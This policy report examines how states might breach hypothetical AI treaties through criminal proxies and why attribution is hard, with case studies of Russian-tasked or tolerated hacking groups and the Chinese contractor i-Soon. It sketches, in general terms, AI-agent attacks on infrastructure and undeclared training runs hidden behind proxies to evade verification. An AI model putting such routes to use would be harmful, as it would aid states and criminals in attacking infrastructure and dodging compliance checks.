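# Criminal Proxies and the Attribution Problem in International AI Agreements

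## AI agreements, proxies and attribution: the basic concepts

Criminal proxies are hackers, gangs and other profit-seeking groups that do work for a state, or work that a state finds useful enough to protect. Governments have long used such groups for operations they want to be able to deny. The attribution problem is the difficulty of establishing who carried out a hostile act and whether a government was behind it. Both matter for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), because a government that promises to limit its use or development of AI could break the promise through a proxy and then deny involvement.

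Suppose states A and B sign a treaty in which each promises not to use AI agents against the other's critical infrastructure and to declare every training run above a certain compute threshold. AI agents are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and compute means both the amount of calculation involved and the chips that perform it. Some months later, B's largest power company shuts down because a ransomware gang whose members live in A has locked its computers and is demanding money to unlock them.

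To establish that A has broken the treaty, B must prove three things. First, it must show that an AI agent carried out the attack, because the treaty covers nothing else. A break-in by human hackers would be a serious crime but not a breach. Second, it must show that this gang was responsible, rather than someone else using the gang's tools. Third, it must show that the gang acted for A in whatever sense the treaty recognises, which is usually the hardest part. A will answer that every country has criminals and that this gang did not act for it, which may be true.

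B's evidence also has more than one audience. The power company's engineers need to know how the intruders got in. B's cabinet needs enough to decide whether to accuse A in public, and B's allies will want some of the same evidence before they join in sanctions. A court or arbitration panel, if the treaty provides for one, will want proof of a legal link between the gang and the state. A is an audience too, because only A's police can arrest the gang. B cannot show all of them the same evidence. For example, it might share intercepted messages with a close ally but refuse to produce them in court, where A would learn how B had obtained them.

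### Proxies and their sponsors

A proxy is a non-state person or group that acts for a state, with any degree of direction, support or protection from it. A criminal proxy is a proxy whose ordinary business is crime for profit. The sponsor is the state on whose behalf, or under whose protection, the proxy acts.

The definition is deliberately wide because real relationships range from paid assignments to a quiet understanding that the police will leave a gang alone while it robs foreigners. If an officer in A's intelligence service chose the power company as the target, the gang is a proxy. If the officer chose nothing but made sure that no prosecutor opened a case, the gang is still a proxy, though under much looser control. But if A's police have never heard of the gang, or lack the means to catch it, the gang is not A's proxy. B would see the same blackout in all of these cases.

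Some scholars doubt that the line between state and non-state is so clean. Qi Haotian, writing in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, points out that companies, platforms and individual developers often sit between state regulation and non-state use. Qi concludes that commitments between governments are not enough on their own. That seems right, but the essays mostly treat malicious groups as a common enemy. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow whose paper opens the collection, bases the case for cooperation on both governments' shared interest in stopping such attacks. A state that sponsors the attacker doesn't share that interest, and Chan's proposed remedies, such as exchanging information on known threat actors, would then give B's information to the gang's protector.

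### Two routes around a promise

The blackout illustrates how a proxy could break an AI agreement for its sponsor by carrying out an AI-enabled attack. Chan describes how hundreds or thousands of AI agents could work in parallel to find weaknesses in a target's systems and write code to exploit them, and gives an attack on a major utility as an example. A small group without experts may now be able to do work that once required a military organisation. This gives a would-be sponsor more proxies to choose from. It also makes A's denial more plausible, because B can no longer argue so easily that only a state could have carried out the attack.

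The other route is prohibited AI development, which involves no attack. A's defence ministry might want a model whose training run would exceed the threshold, but not want to declare the run. A private company with no formal tie to the ministry could train the model, perhaps on chips rented in a third country, and hand it over. Every declaration A files about its own data centres would still be accurate. The company would be a proxy, but not a criminal one unless it also broke the law to get its chips.

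Governments already worry about rented foreign compute, though for other reasons. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). These export controls target commercial access. They show that a limit on what happens inside a country's borders leaves out much of the compute its companies can use, but they are not evidence that any state trains models through proxies.

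The victim of an attack has every reason to call investigators, who must then establish who was behind it. But B may never learn of an undeclared training run, because it has no victim to report it.

B needs verification there, meaning methods for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. Michael O'Hanlon, also writing in the Brookings collection, is pessimistic about this. He argues that computers and biological laboratories lack the large and distinctive physical footprint that made nuclear arms control easier, and that states have never agreed on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. But according to Chan's paper, the most powerful AI computing clusters are in just two countries, the United States and China, so the very largest training runs can happen in few places. Chip inventories and inspections might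 catch those runs and miss smaller ones.

Verification and attribution are separate tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Inspectors could visit every data centre that A has declared, find no violations, and still know nothing about the company abroad. Or B could learn of that company's training run from a defector and still be unable to connect it to A's ministry.

### Three senses of attribution

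Officials and journalists use "attribution" for at least three things, and arguments about whether a government has "proved" its case often mix them up.

Technical attribution means using evidence to identify the machines, tools and people behind an operation. In the example, B's investigators might trace the malicious software, the ransom payments and a careless login to four people in one of A's cities. Their conclusion comes with a degree of confidence, which may be very high. Even a complete technical attribution may not show whether anyone in A's government knew about the operation.

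Political attribution is a government's decision to name another state as responsible. The decision depends only partly on evidence. B might have excellent evidence against A but say nothing because the two are close to a trade deal or because an accusation would expose a spy. B might also accuse A within days, based on a guess, because an election is coming and half the country is without power. Outsiders cannot tell from the accusation alone whether it rests on strong evidence.

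Legal attribution is a finding that a private group's conduct counts in law as the act of a state. The standard can be strict. Under the "effective control" test, a state is responsible for a group's operation only if it directed that specific operation. Suppose B intercepts a message in which one of A's officers assures the gang's leader that the police will leave him alone as long as he keeps to foreign targets. B now knows who attacked the power company and has good grounds for naming A in public. But B would probably lose under the effective control test, because the message contains no instruction to attack the power company or any other particular target. B might do better by claiming that A failed in its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps against harm done to other states from its territory. A would then be responsible for its own inaction, but the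 attack itself would still legally be the gang's.

Legal attribution can also come before technical attribution. If A's president went on television and adopted the attack as A's own, the legal question would be largely settled, even if B's investigators were still arguing about which members of the gang had carried it out.

All of this assumes that the technical work is right, but an attacker may have planted evidence to blame someone else, which is called a false flag. Chan raises the possibility that a non-state group could attack one country while making the attack appear to come from another, and proposes an emergency line between Washington and Beijing so that the two governments can clarify the source before they escalate. Such a line would help A a great deal if it were innocent, since A could open its own records and help find the culprit. It would help B less if A were the sponsor,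 because A would use the line to deny everything. B would then have to judge the denial by what A did next, such as whether it made arrests or handed over the gang's servers.

### What states have agreed as of December 2026

No binding agreement between states limits AI-enabled attacks or the training of powerful models and also includes a way to verify compliance. There are only a few understandings, most of them between the United States and China, and some proposals.

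The earliest of the understandings dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Lima that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had until then resisted publicly declaring this, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh item includes a China–US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange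 in November 2026, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The American version is much the same, except that the White House fact sheet refers throughout to "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration prefers to "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found that public statements leave out who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert and what the other side should do on receiving one.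 It also reports a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical accident as an attack.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), also found no major breakthroughs, though analysts cited in it considered the working-level contacts worthwhile. The statement closest to the proxy problem came from the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi, who said the two leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), but the ministry's list of deliverables contains no such commitment.

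Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Pacific economies. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Most of the public record of that understanding comes from Bessent. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted nine days later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

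It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue itself met in November. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters described a separate session in its account of the Shenzhen meeting. Officials may have met quietly or treated the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, but it is just as possible that they postponed the dialogue. The only known AI result from that month is therefore the understanding that Bessent described. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami.

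Agreement among a wider group of states is further off. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would be a step towards verification if other governments accepted them. Stan reports that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, and quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

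In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed the same month that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

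If A and B had only the arrangements that Washington and Beijing have now, B would get little help from them after the blackout. The understanding on military AI would not apply unless B could show that the gang was in effect part of A's armed forces. B could try the incident channel, but if it works as Bessent described, each government reports trouble with its own models. The gang may have used a model from a company in B, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge. A would then have no evident duty to call. With no compute threshold that A could have exceeded and no inspectors to send, B would have to take whatever evidence it had to its allies and the press.

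## Criminal groups that Russian agencies task or protect

Much of what the public knows about criminal proxies concerns Russia, and most of it comes from governments that Russian hackers have attacked. They have published indictments, sanctions lists and intelligence summaries that name officers, hackers and companies. Moscow rejects all of the accusations. The allegations differ a great deal. Some describe an officer choosing targets for a hacker, while others describe gangs that nobody in Russia arrests, which is much weaker evidence that the gangs act for the state.

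### Why a state would use criminals

Criminal hackers have skills that an intelligence service would otherwise have to teach, and sometimes they have already broken into useful computers. They cost little because they live on what they steal, and a service can reward them partly by leaving them alone. A service can also deny involvement more easily, because investigators who find a known gang's tools in a victim's network will at first suspect an ordinary crime. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), a study of the war in Ukraine for the London policy institute Chatham House, adds that proxies extend Russia's reach and help to shield the state and individuals from sanctions.

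Using criminals also has drawbacks for the Russian state. Criminals want money, and may use access they gained for the state to run their own frauds, which gives the victim more chances to notice the intrusion. They boast and quarrel, and foreign police can arrest those who live or travel abroad. A government that traces an attack to a protected gang may retaliate against Russia for something no Russian official ordered.

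Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose aims differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. Employers manage the problem with contracts, supervision and, if necessary, lawsuits. An intelligence officer can't sue a hacker, and closer supervision makes the proxy less deniable, because every instruction, payment or progress report is a record that might later prove the state's involvement. Officers can still threaten arrest, which works well on a hacker who is wanted in other countries and safe only in Russia.

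Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) sorts these relationships by how much control the state keeps. In delegation, the state assigns a task to a proxy and controls it closely; Maurer's main example is the United States and its private contractors. In orchestration, the state gives money, tools or encouragement to a group that already shares its goals, without directing each operation. Sanctioning, in the sense of permitting, is the loosest of the three: the state knowingly tolerates a group it could stop because it benefits from the group's activity. All three involve a principal–agent problem. Delegation requires supervision, which leaves traces, while orchestration replaces some of that supervision with shared beliefs. A state that merely permits a gang's crimes has given up most of its control, except perhaps over whom the gang must not target.

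Hakmeh and colleagues build on Maurer's work with a finer typology of the groups around the Russian state.

| Category | Relationship with the state | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies commissioned by intelligence services | High to medium control, with some freedom over timing, methods or tools | Hacktivists guided for one campaign; contractors hired for a time |
| Tolerated criminal groups | Medium control; they avoid targets in Russia and allied countries | Conti, TrickBot, REvil, LockBit |
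| Mercenaries and contractors | Medium control, through paid work | Commercial hacking firms; contractors tied to private military companies |
| Ideological hacktivists | Low to medium control; mostly self-directed, with publicity from state media | KillNet, XakNet, NoName057(16), CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn |
| Commercial enablers | Knowing provision of services, without state direction | Hosting companies, VPN services |
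| Influence operators | Anything from state direction to opportunism | Leak operations, Telegram channels |

The ratings are approximate, as Hakmeh and colleagues acknowledge, because groups rebrand, split and change roles. "Medium control" looks too high for gangs that the state only tolerates, since the one rule they clearly follow is to spare Russian victims. The study's definition of a cyber proxy also includes groups that are merely aligned with a state, but a gang that shares Moscow's enemies may not be acting for anyone. Volunteers in the IT Army of Ukraine and various hacktivists have run operations in support of Ukraine's defence, and by the same standard any that Kyiv directs, supports or protects are its proxies.

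Cases can be distinguished by what officials did. Officials task a group when they give it a target or a job. They protect it when they take steps to keep it safe, such as warning it about an investigation. They tolerate it when they know about it and could act but do nothing. The same hacker may be tasked, protected and tolerated, sometimes for different crimes.

### Yahoo

The most detailed public account of tasking dates from March 2017, when US prosecutors charged two officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, and two hackers over a breach that exposed at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* (2017) sets out the allegations.

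US grand juries had indicted one of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, in 2012 and 2013. Police in a European country arrested him in June 2013, but he escaped to Russia before he could be extradited. That July, Interpol members including Russia received a Red Notice seeking his detention. Instead of detaining him, the FSB officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, allegedly put him to work.

According to the prosecutors, in late 2014 Belan copied at least part of Yahoo's user database and got into Yahoo's internal tool for managing accounts. The three men could then forge cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a user who has already logged in, and they entered at least 6,500 accounts. Some belonged to people an intelligence service would want to monitor, such as Russian journalists, Russian and American officials, and staff of a Russian cybersecurity company. Others belonged to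 employees of a US airline and a Swiss bitcoin firm.

In return, Belan got refuge, and the officers gave him sensitive information about FSB investigations and the agency's techniques for identifying hackers, which would have helped him avoid foreign police. He also used his access to Yahoo to make money for himself. He searched mailboxes for credit card and gift card numbers, enabled the theft of contacts from at least 30 million accounts for a spam campaign, and redirected some of Yahoo's search traffic to earn commissions.

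The other hacker, Karim Baratov, was a 22-year-old living in Canada. When the officers learned that a target had an account with another provider, they passed the name to Baratov and paid him for the password. They gave him more than 80 accounts to break into.

On this account, the FSB officers tasked both men and protected one of them. Prosecutors do not allege that anyone ordered Belan's frauds, but they do allege that the officers "facilitated" his other crimes with the information they gave him. A Russian journalist and a target of the spam campaign were victims of the same intrusion, but the FSB had picked only the journalist.

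The officers' unit was also the FBI's point of contact in Moscow on cybercrime. If the FBI had asked the unit for help with the breach, the request would have gone to colleagues of the officers running it.

The charges came about three years after the conspiracy began and a little over two years after the theft of the database. Yahoo and Google cooperated with the FBI, so investigators had records from the companies whose systems and users the hackers had attacked. Canadian authorities arrested Baratov on 14 March 2017. The other three defendants lived in Russia, out of reach of a US court. The indictment is only an accusation, but it specifies people, dates and payments, so a reader can see what would have to be false for the denial to be true.

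### Evil Corp

*Evil Corp* (2024), a paper that Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) published with the FBI and the Australian Federal Police, describes a family business in Moscow that moved from bank fraud into ransomware. Its founder, Maksim Yakubets, employed his father, brother and cousins and worked from offices that included two cafés. The group extorted $300 million from victims around the world, including hospitals and government bodies.

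According to the paper, Russian intelligence services tasked Evil Corp before 2019 with cyber-attacks and espionage against NATO countries. Yakubets was the main contact. He had, or was trying to build, relationships with officials in the FSB, the GRU (military intelligence) and the SVR (foreign intelligence).

Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior official of the secretive FSB unit Vympel and the father-in-law of Evil Corp's leader, Maksim Yakubets, arranged many of the group's contacts with Russian agencies. After the United States sanctioned and indicted members of the group in December 2019, he gave its senior members security and used his influence to make sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them. Family ties may also have eased the principal–agent problem, because an officer who was unhappy with Yakubets could complain to his father-in-law. The Record, a cybersecurity news site,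 reported that investigators saw a more traditional hierarchy in Evil Corp than in other Russian gangs and that its leaders and their families socialised together.

The NCA alleges tasking until about 2019 and protection after that. A ransomware attack that Evil Corp carried out in 2021 may therefore have had no sponsor beyond the people who protected the group from the police. *Operation Cronos continues*, an analysis by the security company Sophos, similarly described the group's links to state-sponsored hacking, apart from Benderskiy's protection, as "less clear", and said the known tasking appeared to pre-date the 2019 indictment. At the time of the indictment, the FBI claimed that Yakubets worked for the FSB.

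The evidence is harder to judge than in the Yahoo case. The NCA and its partners cite police intelligence, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, industry reports and open sources, but they do not identify any operation that Russian intelligence ordered or any victim of one. People outside those agencies therefore have to trust their claim that the tasking happened. The paper also came out about five years after the period it describes.

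Tolerance is easier to see than tasking. Igor Turashev, who fell out with Yakubets in 2019 and led the development of a rival ransomware strain, has been under US indictment since December of that year. In 2022 he and his company came third in a hackathon organised by Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. He entered under his company's name, which suggests he was not worried about the local police.

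Yakubets's deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, became an affiliate of LockBit, using that gang's ransomware for a share of the proceeds. The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) announced this along with UK sanctions on 16 members of Evil Corp. Investigators who traced a LockBit attack to Ryzhenkov would know that his former gang once worked for Russian intelligence, but they would still have no evidence that any official knew about the attack.

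### GameOver Zeus, Trickbot and Conti

Evil Corp grew out of an older circle of Russian-speaking criminals, who did not necessarily all have the same government contacts. Yakubets had worked with Evgeniy Bogachev and Vitaly Kovalev since at least 2009. Between 2011 and 2014, Yakubets and Kovalev belonged to a network called The Business Club, which used GameOver Zeus, malicious software that stole from bank accounts. A police operation shut down GameOver Zeus in 2014. The *Evil Corp* paper devotes a page to ties between criminals and Russian intelligence, but it attributes none to Bogachev and contains no evidence that the state tasked or protected him. His association with Yakubets is still a reason to investigate him.

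Kovalev's case is less clear. He held a senior role in Trickbot, a gang whose malware infected computers around the world, and Britain and the United States sanctioned him for it in 2023. The NCA and its partners state that he had "a relationship" with the Russian intelligence services but do not describe it. It could have been anything from taking regular assignments to bribing an officer to ignore his crimes.

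The European Union also sanctioned Kovalev, in July 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) identifies him as the man behind the online name "Stern" and as a senior figure in both Trickbot and Conti, a ransomware operation from the same group of developers. The Council cites attacks on health services and banks and heavy economic damage. It alleges no link to the Russian state, but it didn't need to, because the EU can sanction anyone involved in a sufficiently serious cyber-attack from outside the Union, whether or not a state was behind it. The omission is therefore weak evidence of whether European governments believe the link exists.

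Hakmeh and colleagues classify both gangs as criminals whom the state tolerates, and who may side with it in wartime and occasionally respond to signals from intelligence officers. That is probably the most the public evidence supports, and it remains unproven that Russian agencies tasked the gangs themselves.

### CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn and NoName057(16)

In December 2025 US prosecutors announced charges concerning two groups that present themselves as patriotic volunteers. Both attacked for political reasons rather than profit, which makes them atypical criminal proxies, but their alleged links to the state are more direct than those of most ransomware gangs.

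According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups* (2025), the GRU "founded, funded, and directed" CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR). Someone using the name "Cyber_1ce_Killer", which prosecutors associate with at least one GRU officer, told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. His organisation also paid for criminal services, including subscriptions to denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. CARR damaged the controls of public water systems in several US states and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. In November 2024 it attacked a meat plant in Los Angeles, where thousands of pounds of meat spoiled and ammonia leaked.

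Prosecutors describe NoName057(16), or NoName, as a "state-sanctioned" project run in part by staff of an organisation that the Russian president established by order in 2018, supposedly to monitor internet safety for young people. The organisation's employees helped to write NoName's attack software and built the network it ran on. Volunteers around the world downloaded the software and lent their computers to the attacks. NoName published a daily ranking of the busiest volunteers and paid those at the top in cryptocurrency. The leaders chose the targets, so a volunteer in another country might know nothing about the Russian institution involved in the attacks.

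The defendant in both cases is Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian national who had been extradited to the United States earlier that year. She pleaded not guilty, and the court scheduled her trials for February and April 2026.

In *Dumb and Dumber*, a commentary for the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2025) took the charges to mean that the Russian government had used both groups for disruptive attacks around the world. Hakmeh and colleagues, writing three months after the announcement and citing it, still placed CARR and NoName among the hacktivists who are "primarily self-directed". The two views are easier to reconcile if the leaders took guidance from officials while most members simply joined in. CARR at times had more than 100 members, some of them juveniles. Its officer reportedly specified kinds of victims, which left CARR to find the particular water plant. A legal case could depend on whether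 such instructions count as direction or encouragement.

Governments disagree about where one group ends and the next begins. American prosecutors treat Z-Pentest as another name for CARR. The Council of the European Union lists it as a separate group made up of members of CARR and NoName, and blames it for an attack on a Danish water utility in December 2024. The Council also describes CARR's tie to the GRU in weaker terms than the Americans do, saying that CARR is "linked to" a GRU centre for special technologies. That centre is Unit 74455, which Britain holds responsible for the NotPetya attack of 2017. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) of GRU hacking calls the unit highly sophisticated. Such a unit is an unlikely partner for teenagers with rented attack tools, but it may not need skilled people when it wants to attract attention and cause confusion.

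The first public penalties came fairly quickly, in July 2024, when the US Treasury sanctioned CARR's leader, Yuliya Pankratova, and its main hacker, Denis Degtyarenko. The charges that named the GRU as the group's founder and funder followed 17 months later, 13 months after the attack on the meat plant.

### The sanctions of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the EU and Britain announced their first joint package of cyber sanctions, which covered spies, front companies, hosting firms, malware sellers and hacktivists. The EU imposed asset freezes and travel bans on nine people and four organisations, and Britain sanctioned 24 targets.

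The case for state control is strongest for Impuls. According to the EU regulation, its owner, Evgeniy Bashev, is an officer of GRU Unit 29155, and the firm handled cover, payments and servers for the unit's hacking while appearing unconnected to the state. It also brought GRU officers together with outside hackers. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* adds that the unit worked with criminals, including Impuls, to recruit hackers from Russian universities. If this is accurate, Impuls was a front for the GRU, and the proxies were the hackers it recruited. A year earlier, the UK government had described the unit's cyber wing as young recruits under experienced handlers, and its operations as "ill-disciplined and haphazard".

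The Council does not allege that any Russian agency directed or protected Media Land, a St Petersburg company that sells "bulletproof" hosting, meaning servers whose owner hides customers' identities and resists police requests to shut them down. It says the company has served the ransomware gangs LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta. When the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of the company and three Russians, the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on the defendants' associates who are linked to foreign governments, or on government-linked use of the company's servers. The offer suggests that American investigators suspect government ties but may not have proof they can publish.

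Britain says Russia has used credentials stolen with Lumma Stealer, a program that collects passwords and other data from infected computers, for espionage. Its announcement doesn't explain how Russia got them. An intelligence service may have bought them like any other customer, in which case the program's sellers may never have known whom they were serving. Russia's use of the stolen credentials does not by itself make the sellers its proxies.

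The accompanying statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), *Cyber / Russia*, condemned criminals, self-proclaimed hacktivists and companies "linked to Russia, including actors operating under its instructions, direction or control". The last words closely follow the rule of international law on when a state is responsible for a private group's conduct, but the statement does not identify which actors they cover. Based on the reasons published in the individual listings, Impuls might qualify but Media Land would not.

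The package also included an accusation that involved no proxy. Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB for an attempted attack on Polish energy facilities, which Britain said could have cut power to 500,000 people in winter. Koroleva (2026), in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*, a report for the investigative outlet OCCRP, pointed out that Centre 16 itself was not among the targets sanctioned that day.

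### Russia's denials

A day later, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters, "We do not accept any of these accusations," according to AFP's *Russia slams 'baseless' EU accusations of cyber attacks* (2026). He said that nobody ever produces evidence, that the sanctions were illegal, and that Russia had learned to get round tens of thousands of earlier restrictions and would keep doing so. *Peskov* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, also includes a remark Vladimir Putin made in early June that European claims about Russian cyber-attacks all rested on the English phrase "highly likely" and that not one had been proven.

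The complaint about evidence is partly fair. A sanctions listing consists of conclusions, and readers of the NCA's account of Evil Corp have to trust the agency's intelligence. But the complaint does not fit the Yahoo charges, in which prosecutors named the FSB officers and described what they gave each hacker and what they received. Peskov denied everything at once. He did not explain, for instance, who Bashev was or why his company was paying for servers, and he did not offer an investigation. This proves little, since a government with nothing to hide might also refuse to answer its opponents point by point, but the specific allegations remain unanswered.

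### Limited results in Ukraine

These groups faced their largest test when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that Russian cyber operations there have been relentless and damaging but have not had the strategic effects Moscow appears to have expected. Four years into the war, Ukraine's government still functioned, its military could communicate and its infrastructure provided essential services.

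Proxies caused disruption. KillNet attacked the websites of governments, hospitals and airports in Germany, Lithuania, Poland and Britain. NoName timed its attacks to coincide with announcements of sanctions or military aid. In late 2022 a group calling itself From Russia With Love used ransomware on Ukrainian defence and logistics organisations, apparently to disrupt them rather than collect a ransom. These operations forced their targets to spend money on defence and reminded Western publics that supporting Ukraine could bring retaliation, but most of the outages were temporary.

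The study gives several reasons for the limited effect. After repeated Russian attacks, Ukraine had been improving its defences since 2014 with more resilient networks, cloud services and practised emergency teams. Its allies and private technology companies then helped it detect attacks and recover from them, often faster than Russia had anticipated. Russia's plans also changed. It had expected a quick victory, but when the war dragged on, its hackers turned to helping troops directly, for example by breaking into soldiers' phones. The last reason points to a change of purpose more than a failure, since intelligence that helps an artillery battery may be more useful to Russia than blocking a website.

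The finding covers all Russian cyber operations, including those of military units, not just those of proxies. According to Ukraine's security service, Unit 74455 carried out one of the worst incidents of the war, the December 2023 attack on Kyivstar, a telephone company with 24 million customers. The study also counts only publicly reported operations, mostly from 2022 to 2024, and states that many others probably remain hidden.

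They are cautious about applying the result elsewhere. Technology companies spend money defending a country at war, their staff risk being treated as combatants, and public sympathy fades. Another country could have weaker networks and face the same groups without that help.

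## Contractors, ransomware partnerships and states posing as criminals

China's security agencies buy much of their hacking from private companies that compete for the work, so Chinese officials often have contracts to enforce, unlike an FSB officer dealing with a criminal hacker. *Hand and Glove* (2025), a study by Jakob Bund of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), puts the number of these companies at more than 100. The companies keep records, and one company's records became public in February 2024.

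### i-Soon

On 16 February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 570 files, images and chat logs from the Chinese company i-Soon, also called Anxun, on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The leaker claimed to be a whistleblower exposing poor working conditions and "low quality" products sold to the government. According to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024), security experts found the files credible and suspected an unhappy former employee or a rival firm.

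i-Soon sold both hacking tools and stolen data. BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a four-part study by Germany's domestic intelligence agency, found 22 products on its price lists, at about €3,500 to €103,000. One promised access to Microsoft email accounts without the owner's knowledge, and another hid the user's identity online. The contract books sorted customers into police, state security, the military and other companies. The Day reported hundreds of deals with Chinese police, worth from $1,400 for a small job to $800,000 for a contract lasting several years. Many of the hackers earned less than $1,000 a month.

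In March 2025 US prosecutors unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* alleges that between about 2016 and 2023, i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. It allegedly charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Its alleged victims included the US Defense Intelligence Agency, the New York State Assembly, two New York newspapers and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia.

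Prosecutors allege that officials ordered some of these break-ins, while i-Soon carried out others on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. The chat logs contain examples of the second kind. In December 2021 the company claimed to have broken into the internal network of the Tibetan government in exile, and 37 minutes later it had found an interested customer. When a state security bureau in southern China asked for material on Hong Kong, an employee offered emails from Malaysia instead. The BfV describes a routine in which i-Soon sent a customer a sample, then delivered the full data set if the customer approved or acquired other data if not. The sample from one Kazakh telecommunications company was 820 gigabytes.

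An officer who orders a break-in to a particular inbox has directed it. Buying the contents afterwards is closer to what Maurer calls orchestration, especially if regular purchases encourage the company to steal more. The victim would have trouble using traces in its network to tell the two apart, because the same employees could have used the same tools either way. In i-Soon's case, outsiders know about the difference mainly because someone leaked the chat logs.

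The i-Soon leak also lets outsiders check the American charges against the company's own papers, which they cannot do with the NCA's account of Evil Corp's work for Russian intelligence. Some of the papers are sales material and so less reliable. In private chats, i-Soon's staff discussed repeated failures to get data out of government agencies, and some local authorities complained about what they had bought.

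The records of i-Soon's official standing are harder to explain away. The BfV found that the company was registered as a supporter of China's national database of software vulnerabilities, at the lowest of three levels, and had to submit at least five new vulnerabilities a year. The company advertised certificates that allowed it to do classified work. It also kept a list of employees who handled confidential material, and the column for overseas relatives and contacts was blank for all of them. No comparable records are public for the Russian gangs.

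The ten defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington suggested that the allegations were a "smear" and asked for conclusions based on sufficient evidence, according to AP's *US charges Chinese hackers, government officials in broad cyberespionage campaign*. Britain sanctioned i-Soon in December 2025, accusing it of targeting more than 80 government and private computer systems, according to the UK government's *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025). One of the leaked spreadsheets lists 80 overseas targets, so the British figure may come from the leak rather than confirm it. Beijing called the sanctions "political manipulation", Arab News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025) reported. The EU sanctioned i-Soon three months later, along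 with the Chinese company Integrity Technology and the Iranian company Emennet Pasargad, and China urged Brussels to "correct its erroneous approach", according to Insurance Journal's *EU Sanctions Chinese and Iranian Companies for Cyberattacks* (2026).

### APT41

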